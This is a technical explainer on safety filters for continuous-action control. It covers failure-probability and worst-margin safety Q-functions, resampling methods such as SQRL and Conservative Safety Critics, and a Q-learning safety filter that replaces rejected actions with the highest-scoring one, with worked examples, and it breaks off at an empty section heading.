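# Choosing safe continuous actions by searching a learned safety Q-function

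## Replacing an unsafe action when only a learned safety score is available

A safety filter is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each action the controller proposes and substitutes another if the proposed one would lead to failure. Engineers have built such filters for cars, aircraft and legged robots, often using equations that predict how the machine moves. When those equations are not available, a filter can use a neural network that has learned from experience to score an action by how safe the machine will be after taking it. The filter can use this score to reject an unsafe action, but it must still search infinitely many possible actions for a safer one before the next action is due, often within a few hundredths of a second.

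The *state*, s, of a car approaching a bend is everything about the car that matters at that moment, such as its position on the track, heading and speed. The *action*, a, is a pair of numbers that set how far to turn the wheel and how hard to brake. Both are continuous, meaning they can take any value within a range. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The driver, or a network that has learned to drive fast, follows a *task policy*, and the action this policy chooses is the *proposed action*. The *dynamics* are the rule that maps s and a to the car's state one control step later, s′.

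Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, relies heavily on *Q-functions*. A Q-function takes a state and an action and returns a number for how well things will go if the system takes that action now and behaves in some specified way afterwards. The number is usually a sum of future rewards, but in a *safety critic*, or safety Q-function, it measures future safety.

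An action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to an *irrecoverable* state, one from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A state is *recoverable* if some sequence of later actions keeps the system out of failure permanently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the recoverable states of a small simulated car on a closed track. The recoverable region shrinks inward from the track edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A filter that checked only the car's current distance to the edge would therefore act too late.

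### Two kinds of safety critic

A *failure-probability critic* estimates the chance of a later failure, with distant failures counting for less. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one from a single signal, I(s), which equals 1 when the system has failed (the robot has fallen, the car has left the track) and 0 otherwise. Write F(s, a) for the score. It satisfies

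F(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ F(s′, a′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, which defines a value now in terms of the value one step later. E is the average over the next states and the next actions a′ that the policy would choose, and the discount factor γ is a little below 1. A failed state scores 1, and any other state scores γ times the average score one step later, so a failure that is certain to happen k steps from now scores γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is sure to happen in twenty steps scores only 0.12.

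Since the next action a′ comes from the policy, the score depends on which policy acts afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an unsafe early policy follows even cautious actions with risky ones, which makes the cautious actions look dangerous in its data. They therefore train the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic already restricts.

A *worst-margin critic* works with a distance. The margin g(s) is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. For a racing car, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, used the smaller of two distances, one to the edge of the track and one to the nearest opponent. The critic estimates the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes action a now and the best possible actions from then on:

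Q(s, a) = min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The score is g(s) if the worst moment is now, and otherwise it is the best score available from the next state. A score of 1.5 metres means that good driving can keep the car at least 1.5 metres inside the limits forever, while a score of −3 metres means that even perfect driving will at some point leave it 3 metres outside. Because of the maximum over a′, the score does not depend on the task policy, so one exact critic would work for both a beginner and a professional. The best score available in a state is its state value, V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), and a state is recoverable exactly when V(s) is zero or more.

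With either critic, the filter compares an action's score to a *threshold*. It accepts the action if the failure probability is at or below the threshold, or if the worst margin is at or above it. For the worst margin, the threshold is zero in the exact theory. Some papers reverse the sign of the margin so that positive numbers mean failure, and their equations therefore have a maximum over time where the equation above has a minimum.

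### Learning the worst margin from experience

The worst-margin equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure. Its classical method computes the value at every point of a grid over the state space. Wang and colleagues needed about 159 million grid points for their simulated car, which has five state variables, and they put the method's practical limit at around six variables.

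Reinforcement learning does not need the grid. The system records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a margin and the next state, and training moves the network's score for the recorded state and action towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. But the undiscounted equation is a poor target because it has false solutions. Suppose the margin is never below −5 and the network outputs −10 for every state and action. Then min{ g(s), −10 } is −10 everywhere, so the equation holds even though the score is useless.

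Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the worst margin learnable with a discounted form:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. The drive ends now with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margin counts. The constant −10 no longer solves the equation, because the first term pulls the score towards g(s). The right-hand side is also a *contraction*. If two score functions differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after an update, because the maximum and minimum cannot widen the gap and the factor γ shrinks it. Repeated exact updates therefore converge on a single solution from any starting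 point. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove the contraction property for a critic that scores a fixed policy under adversarial disturbances.

Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions where these exist, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Grid methods cannot handle that many dimensions, so the results for the larger systems cannot be checked against a grid solution.

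Discounting can make the filter accept unsafe actions. For example, a car might be 10 metres from the edge, 5 metres from it one step later, and then 1 metre off the track permanently, whatever the driver does. Its true score is −1 from the start. With γ = 0.9, the discounted score is −1 at the end, −0.4 one step earlier and +0.64 at the start, so a filter with a threshold of zero would accept an action at the start even if the network had learned its target perfectly. With γ = 0.99, the starting score is −0.83 and the filter rejects the action. Hsu and colleagues note that this safety-only form, unlike the one they derive for reaching a goal while avoiding failure, is not guaranteed to err on the side of caution.

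Raising γ towards 1 recovers the true safe set but weakens the contraction. Cutting an initial error to a hundredth of its size takes at most 44 full rounds of exact updates at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Training therefore often starts with a low γ and raises it; *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes from 0.9 to 0.99 in its humanoid-robot baseline. The paper's own method uses one parameter to keep the update a contraction and another to lengthen the look-ahead. It draws a random number of steps, averaging 100 at the main setting, takes the worst margin the robot met over those steps, and only sometimes uses the network's estimate of what follows. In the paper's tests, this located the border of the safe set more accurately than one-step updates did, but the resulting value describes a fixed policy rather than the best possible behaviour. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman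 Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also addresses the distortion caused by discounting, using a discounted operator that leaves the border of the reachable set where the undiscounted theory puts it.

### Why the score has to include the action

A filter can use a state value V to check whether the car is recoverable now. To judge a proposed action with V, it also needs the dynamics f to compute the state the action leads to. The standard filter that Wang and colleagues set out tests whether V(f(s, a)) is at least zero.

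A state-action score avoids the problem because the network learned during training to connect each action with what followed, using next states s′ produced by the simulator or the real machine. When the filter runs, it needs only s and a. Oh and colleagues rely on this in Assetto Corsa, a racing simulator whose physics they treat as a black box.

A filter could also monitor V(s) in the current state and take over when it reaches zero. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter and use it as a baseline. Because the test ignores the proposed action, the filter overrides a driver at the border even if they are already braking correctly. It also still requires a search, since V(s) is the maximum of Q over all actions.

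### Three ways to choose a replacement

Once a filter has rejected the proposed action, it can define the replacement in three ways.

- **Draw from the task policy subject to the threshold.** The filter samples from the policy's own distribution, with the probability of every unacceptable action set to zero. Srinivasan and colleagues use this rule, which keeps the behaviour close to what the policy would have done anyway.
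- **Find the nearest acceptable action.** The filter minimises the distance ‖a − a_proposed‖ among actions that pass the threshold. Oh and colleagues choose this for human drivers, who notice and resent large corrections.
- **Find the highest-scoring action.** The filter ignores the proposal and takes the action that the critic rates safest.

All three are trivial when there are only a few actions to choose from. Suppose the car has six possible actions, the driver proposes action A, and a worst-margin critic with a threshold of zero returns the scores in the last column. Steering ranges from 0 (straight) to 1 (full lock into the bend), and braking ranges from 0 to 1.

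| Action | Steering | Brake | Probability under the task policy | Distance from A | Score (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 | −3.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| F | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.28 | −0.5 |

C, D and E are acceptable. A draw from the restricted policy gives C half the time, D a third of the time and E a sixth of the time. The nearest acceptable action is D, and the highest-scoring one is E. Six evaluations of the critic are enough to get all of these answers exactly. D barely disturbs the driver but leaves 20 centimetres to spare, while E brakes almost fully and leaves a metre and a half.

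Continuous actions don't come as a finite list that can be searched. One could make a list by dividing each control into 21 levels, which gives 441 combinations for steering and brake, 9,261 with throttle added, and 1.8 billion for a robot arm with seven joints. The racing filter of Oh and colleagues runs 30 times a second, so each search has about 33 milliseconds. Even a fine grid can also miss a narrow range of acceptable actions between its points.

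This difficulty affects each rule differently. Drawing from the policy is easy as long as the policy often proposes acceptable actions. In the table, 24% of its proposals are acceptable, so finding one takes about four draws on average; at 1% it would take a hundred. To find the nearest acceptable action, the filter needs the border of the acceptable set, and a neural network gives no formula for that border. The lack of a dynamics model matters most for this rule. Wang and colleagues show that when the dynamics are known and the action enters them linearly, the safety condition in a common type of filter becomes a linear inequality in the action, and a standard solver can find the nearest acceptable action in real time. A neural network's score lacks this structure and may have several separate peaks.

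Finding the highest-scoring action is a long-known problem in reinforcement learning, because ordinary Q-learning also needs a maximum over actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the usual solutions, including sampling methods, exact optimisation over the network, and a second network that learns to output the maximising action. This second network is called an *actor*, or a *safety actor* when the critic (the Q-function) measures safety. It learns by following the critic's slope uphill, and Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, stress that this finds only locally best actions. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) gives an example close to the present problem, in which some ranges of action for a pendulum are invalid or unsafe and the actor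 got stuck on a minor peak of the final Q-function.

The worst-margin Bellman equation also contains the maximum, so the search matters during training too. *CrossSafe* (2026) notes that researchers have used actor-critic algorithms, which train the actor and critic together, for systems with continuous actions. If the actor misses the best next action, the training target is too low, and the critic learns to reject actions from which a better policy could still have recovered.

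### What an exact critic and an exact search would guarantee

If the worst-margin critic is exact and undiscounted, and the search always finds an acceptable action when one exists, then a deterministic system that starts in a recoverable state never fails. In a recoverable state V(s) is at least zero, so some action scores at least zero, and the search finds such an action. By the Bellman equation, its score is the smaller of the present margin g(s) and the next state's value V(s′), so both are at least zero. The next state is therefore recoverable too, and the same argument applies. It holds for any acceptable action, so all three selection rules have this guarantee, provided that the task policy gives some probability to acceptable actions when the filter draws from it.

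Srinivasan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the discounted chance of failure stays at or below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the critic is exact for the states and actions in its training data, that these data cover everything the system will later encounter, and that every safe state has a safe action.

In practice, the critic is a network trained on limited experience, so it can score an unsafe action as acceptable, which is called a *false acceptance*. The search also generates and scores only a limited number of actions, called *candidates*, so it may find none that passes even when a safe action exists. More candidates make this less likely, but they also make the search more likely to land on a *spurious optimum*, a peak in the learned score that the true safety value does not have.

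## Resampling until an action passes: SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics

The simplest replacement for a rejected action is another action from the same policy. In each state, most policies trained by reinforcement learning define a probability distribution over actions, and the controller draws one. If the safety critic rejects it, the controller can keep drawing until one passes. This procedure, called *rejection sampling*, requires a critic that can score any action, but it doesn't use the critic's slope or a dynamics model.

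Two groups published safety critics of this kind in October 2020. Srinivasan and colleagues called their method Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, combined resampling with a critic trained to overestimate risk. Both groups wanted robots to have fewer accidents while learning a task, so the policy behind the filter changes during training. Both used a critic that estimates the probability of failure, and they tested only in simulation. These early results are weak evidence of how well filters work in 2026.

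### How SQRL selects an action

SQRL trains in two phases. In pre-training, the robot practises an easier version of its task in a setting where failures do no harm, such as a simulator, and learns a task policy and a critic together. In fine-tuning, it learns the harder target task while the critic filters its actions. At each control step of fine-tuning, the program does the following:

1. It draws k candidates from the task policy.
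2. It scores them and discards those whose predicted failure probability is above the threshold ε.
3. It picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with more weight on those the policy was more likely to choose.
4. If no candidate remains, it executes the one with the lowest predicted failure probability.

The weighting in step 3 makes SQRL favour the policy's preferred actions more than a simple restriction of the policy would. Likely actions already appear more often among the draws, so in the six-action table above an even choice among the acceptable candidates would match the restricted policy's 50% C, 33% D and 17% E. Weighting each candidate by its probability counts the policy's preference a second time and gives 64%, 29% and 7%. (The paper describes the weights as proportional to the log probability. Logarithms can be negative, so this calculation uses the probabilities themselves.)

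When no candidate passes, the least risky one is typically an action that steadies the robot. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that such actions prevent failure but leave the robot little chance to earn reward for the rest of the episode.

The critic also trains the policy. SQRL builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards a policy both for doing well and for staying random. During fine-tuning, SQRL adds this term to the objective:

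ν · (ε − F(s, a))

Here F is the critic's score, and ν is a weight that rises during training while the predicted risk of the policy's actions exceeds ε. The policy therefore learns to propose fewer actions that the filter would reject.

### Exploring just below the threshold

During pre-training, the program instead resamples until it finds an action whose predicted failure probability is just below ε, so the robot takes the riskiest actions that still pass the critic's threshold.

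The purpose is to get informative data. A filter's decisions depend on where the critic places the border between accepted and rejected actions. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic learns almost nothing when an action scored 0.001 turns out to be harmless. If an action scored 0.09 makes the robot fall, the filter has probably accepted an action it should have rejected, and the critic can move the border. Such falls do little harm in pre-training, but the same error during fine-tuning would cause a real accident. Srinivasan and colleagues mention another way to find these actions, the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly concentrates its samples around the best ones so far.

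Their implementation also departs from the theory by taking the next action in the critic's Bellman target from the unfiltered policy instead of the filtered one. It does this because the critic is too pessimistic early in training and would reject most of the safe actions that lead to reward. An unfiltered next action is usually riskier than a filtered one, so the learned score probably tends to overstate the risk of the filtered policy that actually runs.

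### The assumptions behind SQRL's safety theorem

SQRL's guarantee on the discounted chance of failure applies to every policy that appears during fine-tuning. The guarantee requires four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not make in the experiments.

- **The critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced.** A network trained on a finite sample is not, and SQRL's critic uses a target that differs from the quantity in the theorem.
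- **An action that can lead directly to a failed state does so with a probability above ε.** This excludes small risks that could each pass the filter and add up over time. With continuous motor noise, however, the chance of slipping into a pit falls smoothly as the robot moves away from it, so actions with a 1% risk do exist. The condition is also slightly too weak. A failure chance of P on the next step contributes only γP to the score, so P must exceed ε/γ to guarantee a rejection. With SQRL's default settings, that is 0.14 rather than 0.1.
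- **The pre-training data cover every state and action that fine-tuning will meet.** The experiments strain this assumption by design, because the target tasks require faster or larger movements. The paper leaves the handling of unfamiliar inputs to future work.
- **Every state that is not yet a failure has an action that may lead to another such state.** A robot halfway through a fall satisfies this condition, because it has not yet hit the ground, but it may have no action that scores below the threshold. The proof needs an acceptable action, and an irrecoverable state has none.

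Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that a critic needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to be accurate, but a robot generates those examples by behaving unsafely. They trained critics on records from simulated robots with different faults, then adapted them to a new fault using a small extra dataset. For a two-legged running robot with a disabled joint, each training dataset held about 400,000 transitions, including some 14,000 violations. The new fault needed another 40,000 transitions, with 2,400 violations. Performance held up with a quarter of that extra data but fell with an eighth. Adaptation cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, so a change in the robot's dynamics can make an existing critic less reliable.

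The guarantee would be weak even if all four assumptions held, because it limits a discounted probability. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, the filter rejects an action if a crash is certain to happen in six steps (a score of 0.12) but accepts it if the crash is certain to happen in seven (0.08). The robot-walking episodes in the experiments last up to 500 steps.

A larger discount would let the critic account for risks further ahead, but it can also make the critic predict risk too widely. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) plotted critics of the same type for several discounts. When the discount was too high, predicted risk covered so much of the state and action space that the critic could barely distinguish safe from unsafe.

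### What SQRL achieved

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. They compared it with four earlier safe-learning methods and with plain soft actor-critic, which went through the same two phases without a safety critic.

In the drunk spider task, an agent navigates in two dimensions while random noise disturbs its movements. A narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and a longer path goes around them. All the methods learned to perform well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, failing in about 1% of episodes.

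The Minitaur, a four-legged robot, learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second in pre-training and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with plain soft actor-critic. In a variant of the task, the researchers raised the friction under the robot's feet by a quarter after pre-training, which also tested the critic under changed dynamics.

In the hardest task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotated a cube. Pre-training covered quarter turns, and fine-tuning added an extra eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but plain soft actor-critic ended up rotating it better. The paper attributes SQRL's weaker rotation to an overly cautious critic.

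They also varied the threshold in the navigation task. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round, and at 0.2 it crossed between the pits. The threshold therefore controls risk, but with the paper's listed discount of 0.65 for this task, it also changes how far ahead the filter detects falls. At 0.05 the filter rejects actions certain to cause a fall within six steps, and at 0.2 only those certain to cause one within three.

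These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from resampling, because SQRL also penalises risk in the policy's objective and explores near the threshold in pre-training, while plain soft actor-critic does neither.

### A critic that overstates risk

False acceptances are the most dangerous errors for a filter, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained their critic to err in the other direction. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overrate actions that the data do not contain, and the conservative version pushes the predicted rewards of such actions down. Since a high score means danger in a failure-probability critic, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the sign. Each update minimises

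α · ( average F over recorded actions − average F over the policy's actions ) + ½ · average (F − target)²

The last term is the usual Bellman fit, with the target computed from recorded transitions. The term in brackets raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the data. The two averages cancel if the policy still behaves as it did when it collected the data, but if it has moved towards unfamiliar actions, their predicted risk goes up.

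The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action. Let π be the probability that the policy chooses an action in a given state and d its share of the recorded actions there. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives

F = target + α · (π/d − 1)

Suppose the policy brakes late 80% of the time and early 20% of the time, while the data contain 40% late and 60% early braking. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the risk score for late braking rises by 0.5 and the score for early braking falls by 0.33. Averaged over the policy's choices, the score rises by 0.33, and this average change can never be negative. But a filter checks actions one at a time, and the guarantee covers only the average, so an action that the policy chooses less often than it appears in the data can end up with too low a score.

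The filter widens this gap because the data contain the actions the robot executed, which the critic rated safer, but not the proposals that were rejected. The extra term therefore raises the scores of rejected actions and lowers those of executed ones, which reinforces the critic's existing ranking. Real failures still correct the ranking through the Bellman fit. The network also shares information between similar actions, so its scores will not follow the formula exactly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with each.

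Other methods use several networks to make them more cautious. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two copies of the critic and used the higher of the two risk estimates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues included a baseline that uses 20 critics and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

### The moving threshold

SQRL keeps its threshold fixed during fine-tuning. In Conservative Safety Critics, it depends on recent accidents:

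ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − V)

Here χ is the failure probability per episode that the user will tolerate, and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. Their difference is the remaining safety budget. The factor 1 − γ divides that budget evenly across the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for the paper's discount of 0.99. If each step adds no more than its share, the total should stay within χ.

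In the main experiments χ was 0.03, so the threshold was only 0.0003 after a round with no failures and 0.0001 at a failure rate of 2%. At 3% or more it was zero or negative, and no action can have a failure probability below zero. Training starts with V set to χ, so the first threshold is zero.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. The bound includes a penalty for how far the policy moves, and it guarantees a failure rate below χ only if the critic's overestimate of risk outweighs that penalty. With the paper's discount, limit on policy changes and worst-case value for the effect of those changes on risk, the overestimate would have to exceed 28. Predicted risks cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not provide this guarantee at the settings of the experiments.

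If the critic overstates risk too much, no action passes and resampling could continue forever. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore stop after 100 draws. They acknowledge that this limit breaks the theoretical guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

### Taking the lowest risk out of 100 draws

According to the paper's main text, the program draws 100 actions and checks which ones pass the threshold. It then executes the action with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not any pass, so the threshold has no effect on which action is chosen. The threshold would matter only if the loop stopped at the first action that passed, as it does in the paper's pseudocode.

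SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics both resample the task policy, but SQRL selects an acceptably safe action that is likely under the policy, while Conservative Safety Critics selects the action with the lowest predicted risk and uses the policy only to generate candidates. On average, only about 1% of the policy's distribution has a lower predicted risk than the safest of 100 draws.

In the six-action example, the policy samples the safest action, E, only 4% of the time, but 100 draws have a 98% chance of including it, and the lowest-risk rule then executes it. SQRL would choose E about 7% of the time. The lowest-risk rule also overrides the policy when its first draw was acceptable. That may suit a robot that must avoid damage while learning, but not a human driver. Because the rule always takes the lowest of many imperfect scores, it tends to select actions whose risk the critic has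 underestimated.

### What Conservative Safety Critics achieved

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. In two, a point-like agent or a car crossed an area containing traps and failed if it spent too long in them. In two more, a Franka Panda robot arm had to push a block across a table, either without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand.

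Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared four baselines. The first was a standard policy-learning algorithm without constraints, and the second was the same algorithm with a 10-point penalty for each failure. The third, constrained policy optimisation, limits expected failures when it updates the policy. The fourth used the ensemble of 20 critics.

The paper plots its failure counts as curves and gives one summary number, a reduction of up to 50% in the rate of catastrophic failures compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Task performance was similar to or better than the baselines'. Constrained policy optimisation and the ensemble also came close to zero failures eventually, but Conservative Safety Critics did so much earlier in training.

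Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ = 0, "quite a few failures" occurred, which the authors attribute mainly to errors in the untrained critic. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 control steps. In the car task, giving every method 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe before training helped all of them, especially Conservative Safety Critics.

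### How many draws it takes

Let p be the probability that an action drawn from the policy passes the threshold. If the draws are independent, it takes 1/p draws on average to find an action that passes, and the probability that k draws all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that a draw passes (p) | Expected draws (1/p) | Chance that 100 draws all fail | Draws needed to cut that chance to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
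| 0.24 | 4.2 | about 10⁻¹² | 26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 135 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 688 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 6,905 |

The top row is the six-action example. At p = 0.05, a hundred draws are almost always enough for one control step, but a robot may spend many steps in a dangerous situation. Over 100 such steps, the chance that at least one search fails is 45%. At p = 0.01, more than a third of searches fail even though an acceptable action exists.

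The number of action dimensions affects resampling only by changing p, the probability that a draw passes. If the policy often proposes acceptable actions, resampling needs few draws whether there are two controls or twenty. But when actions are drawn uniformly from the whole action space, p can fall quickly as dimensions are added. For example, if half the range of each joint on a seven-joint arm is acceptable, independently of the others, only 1 in 128 uniform draws passes.

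The search takes little computation when p is high. All the candidates share the same state, so the network can score them as one batch. SQRL's critic has two hidden layers of 256 units, and scoring 100 candidates takes about 6.6 million multiplications between those layers, which a modern processor can do well within a control step of 33 milliseconds. The work grows in proportion to the number of draws, so the 6,905 draws in the bottom row would take about 450 million multiplications. Neither paper reports how long its search takes.

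### When the policy almost never proposes a safe action

Resampling works worst when the task policy's distribution is narrow and centered on unsafe actions. Suppose a racing policy draws its steering from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the car will stay on the track only if it steers at 0.4 or more. Acceptable actions are at least four standard deviations above the mean, so only about 1 in 32,000 draws is acceptable, and a search with 100 draws fails 99.7% of the time.

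The fallback does not solve the problem. If more steering is safer, the least risky of 100 draws steers at about 0.33 on average, which is better than 0.2 but still sends the car off the track. Ten thousand draws raise the average to only about 0.39. The car is physically able to take the safe action, but the search almost never samples it.

SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics reduce this danger by penalising risk while training the policy, which moves its distribution towards acceptable actions. Soft actor-critic also keeps the policy from becoming too narrow. A filter that protects a finished controller cannot retrain the policy, so it has neither advantage. If the controller is a human driver, the filter has no distribution to resample from, because the driver supplies one action at a time.

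A straightforward remedy is to take the replacement action from a separate policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues train this *recovery policy* to minimise predicted risk, and use its action whenever the critic rejects the task policy's proposal. They compared this with five earlier methods, including their own version of SQRL, which used the same pre-trained critic but resampled until an action passed. Srinivasan and Finn, who co-wrote the SQRL paper, also worked on this study. Across six simulated tasks, the recovery approach achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per constraint violation as the next best method. The earlier methods often completed a similar number of tasks but violated constraints far more often.

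In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the risk but the replacement actions failed to avert it. On tasks where a robot arm had to extract a block without toppling others, a recovery network trained directly on the critic did much worse than a planner that used a learned dynamics model. The authors suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

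If the program has a verified set of safe actions, it can sample directly from that set, and every sample passes. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this as one of two common ways to replace an action, along with handing control to a failsafe controller. A learned critic only scores each action it receives, so it doesn't provide such a set.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far an improved policy may depart from a known safe one. It draws samples from one of the two policies and accepts or rejects them using the ratio of the policies' probabilities instead of a critic. Sampling from the improved policy is efficient when the limit is loose, because few samples are rejected, but sampling from the safe policy wastes fewer samples when the limit is tight.

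Some learned safety filters still use sampling. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter for simulated robot arms that takes its safety rules in ordinary language. When a worst-margin critic rejects the proposed action, the filter draws several candidates from a safety actor and adds random variations of the proposal. It then executes the acceptable candidate nearest to the proposal. This worked better overall than executing the first action drawn from the safety actor. The variations can include a small correction when one is enough, and the safety actor can supply candidates far from anything the task policy would propose.

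## Taking the highest-scoring action: the Q-learning safety filter of Sue and colleagues

Resampling can only find actions that the task policy is reasonably likely to propose. A filter avoids this limit if it replaces a rejected proposal with the action that the critic scores as safest, regardless of how likely the task policy is to propose it. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) presented such a filter at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025, after first posting the paper as *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024). Sue (2025) and Choudhary (2025) give more detail in their master's theses, *Reinforcement Learning Control of Shape Memory Alloy Based Soft Robotic Platform* and *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, respectively.

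The filter compares the score of the proposed action with a threshold ε, where higher scores are safer:

- If Q(s, a_proposed) > ε, it executes the proposed action.
- Otherwise, it executes the action a that has the highest Q(s, a).

In the six-action example, this rule replaces A with E, although D is also acceptable and nearer to A.

The task policy does not influence the replacement action, so the same filter can work with any controller. Sue and colleagues train a task policy and the safety critic at the same time and from the same experience, but with separate rewards and data stores. Users can then swap in another task policy without retraining the critic.

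### A penalty that grows with time

The critic estimates neither a failure probability nor a worst margin. It is an ordinary Q-function whose reward r measures safety:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The reward for a step from s to s′ at time t has three cases:

- **Both states are within the limits:** r = l(s), the distance from s to the nearest failure divided by the largest such distance anywhere. It lies between 0 and 1.
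- **The step causes the failure:** r = −1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ)).
- **The system had already failed:** r = −1.

The purpose is to give recoverable states positive values and irrecoverable states negative ones, so that zero is the natural threshold. This is easy for recoverable states because the best behaviour there earns a positive reward at every step, which makes the total positive.

An irrecoverable state also earns positive rewards until the failure happens. Suppose the system is in such a state at time t and will stay within the limits for n more steps before it fails. The rewards for those steps add up to at most (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). The penalty comes at time t + n and has size 1/(γᵗ⁺ⁿ(1 − γ)), and discounting multiplies it by γⁿ. The two powers of n cancel, which gives

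V(s) ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)) < 0

The penalty therefore counts equally no matter how far away the failure is, and it always exceeds the rewards collected before the failure. A fixed penalty counts less the further away the failure is. The table compares the two penalties for γ = 0.99, starting at time zero, with the full reward of 1 for each safe step and an episode that ends at the failure.

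| Safe steps before the failure | Score with a fixed penalty of 100 | Score with the growing penalty | Size of the growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −80.9 | −90.4 | 111 |
| 50 | −21.0 | −60.5 | 165 |
| 100 | +26.8 | −36.6 | 273 |
| 200 | +73.2 | −13.4 | 746 |

With the fixed penalty, a state that leads to certain failure in a hundred steps has a positive score, so a filter with a threshold of zero would accept the action leading to it. Other filters use a fixed penalty but interpret the score differently. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for a failure, and treats the score as a lower bound on the expected time to failure.

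The growing penalty makes the critic harder to train. At γ = 0.99, no safe state can score above 100, but the penalty for a failure at step 500 is about 15,000. Sue and colleagues therefore limit the length of training episodes, so the critic is never trained on failures that would come later. The state must also include the time t, because the penalty depends on it. Distant failures still get negative scores, but these approach zero (−13.4 in the last row), so a small error in the network can make them positive.

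### The safety proof and where it needs exactness

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, the critic is exact, the threshold is zero and the system starts in a recoverable state. The filter then keeps it safe, by the same kind of argument as with an exact worst-margin critic:

1. V(s) is positive, so some action has a positive score.
2. The filter executes the proposed action if its score is positive and the highest-scoring action if not, so the executed action always has a positive score.
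3. Any action that leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state has a negative score, so the next state must be recoverable.

Step 2 needs the exact maximum, because an approximate search can return an action with a negative score even when another action has a positive one. Step 3 needs the exact Q-function, because a positive score guarantees a recoverable next state only if the score is correct. An error in the learned Q-function can therefore break the guarantee both when the filter accepts a proposal and when it chooses a replacement.

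*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* proves step 3 by treating the reward as negative whenever an action leaves the recoverable region. The reward is negative only if the action leads directly to a failure. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state that is not yet a failure still earns the positive reward l(s), and its score is negative only because of the later penalty. The conclusion still holds because the inequality above covers this case.

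### A safety actor instead of a search

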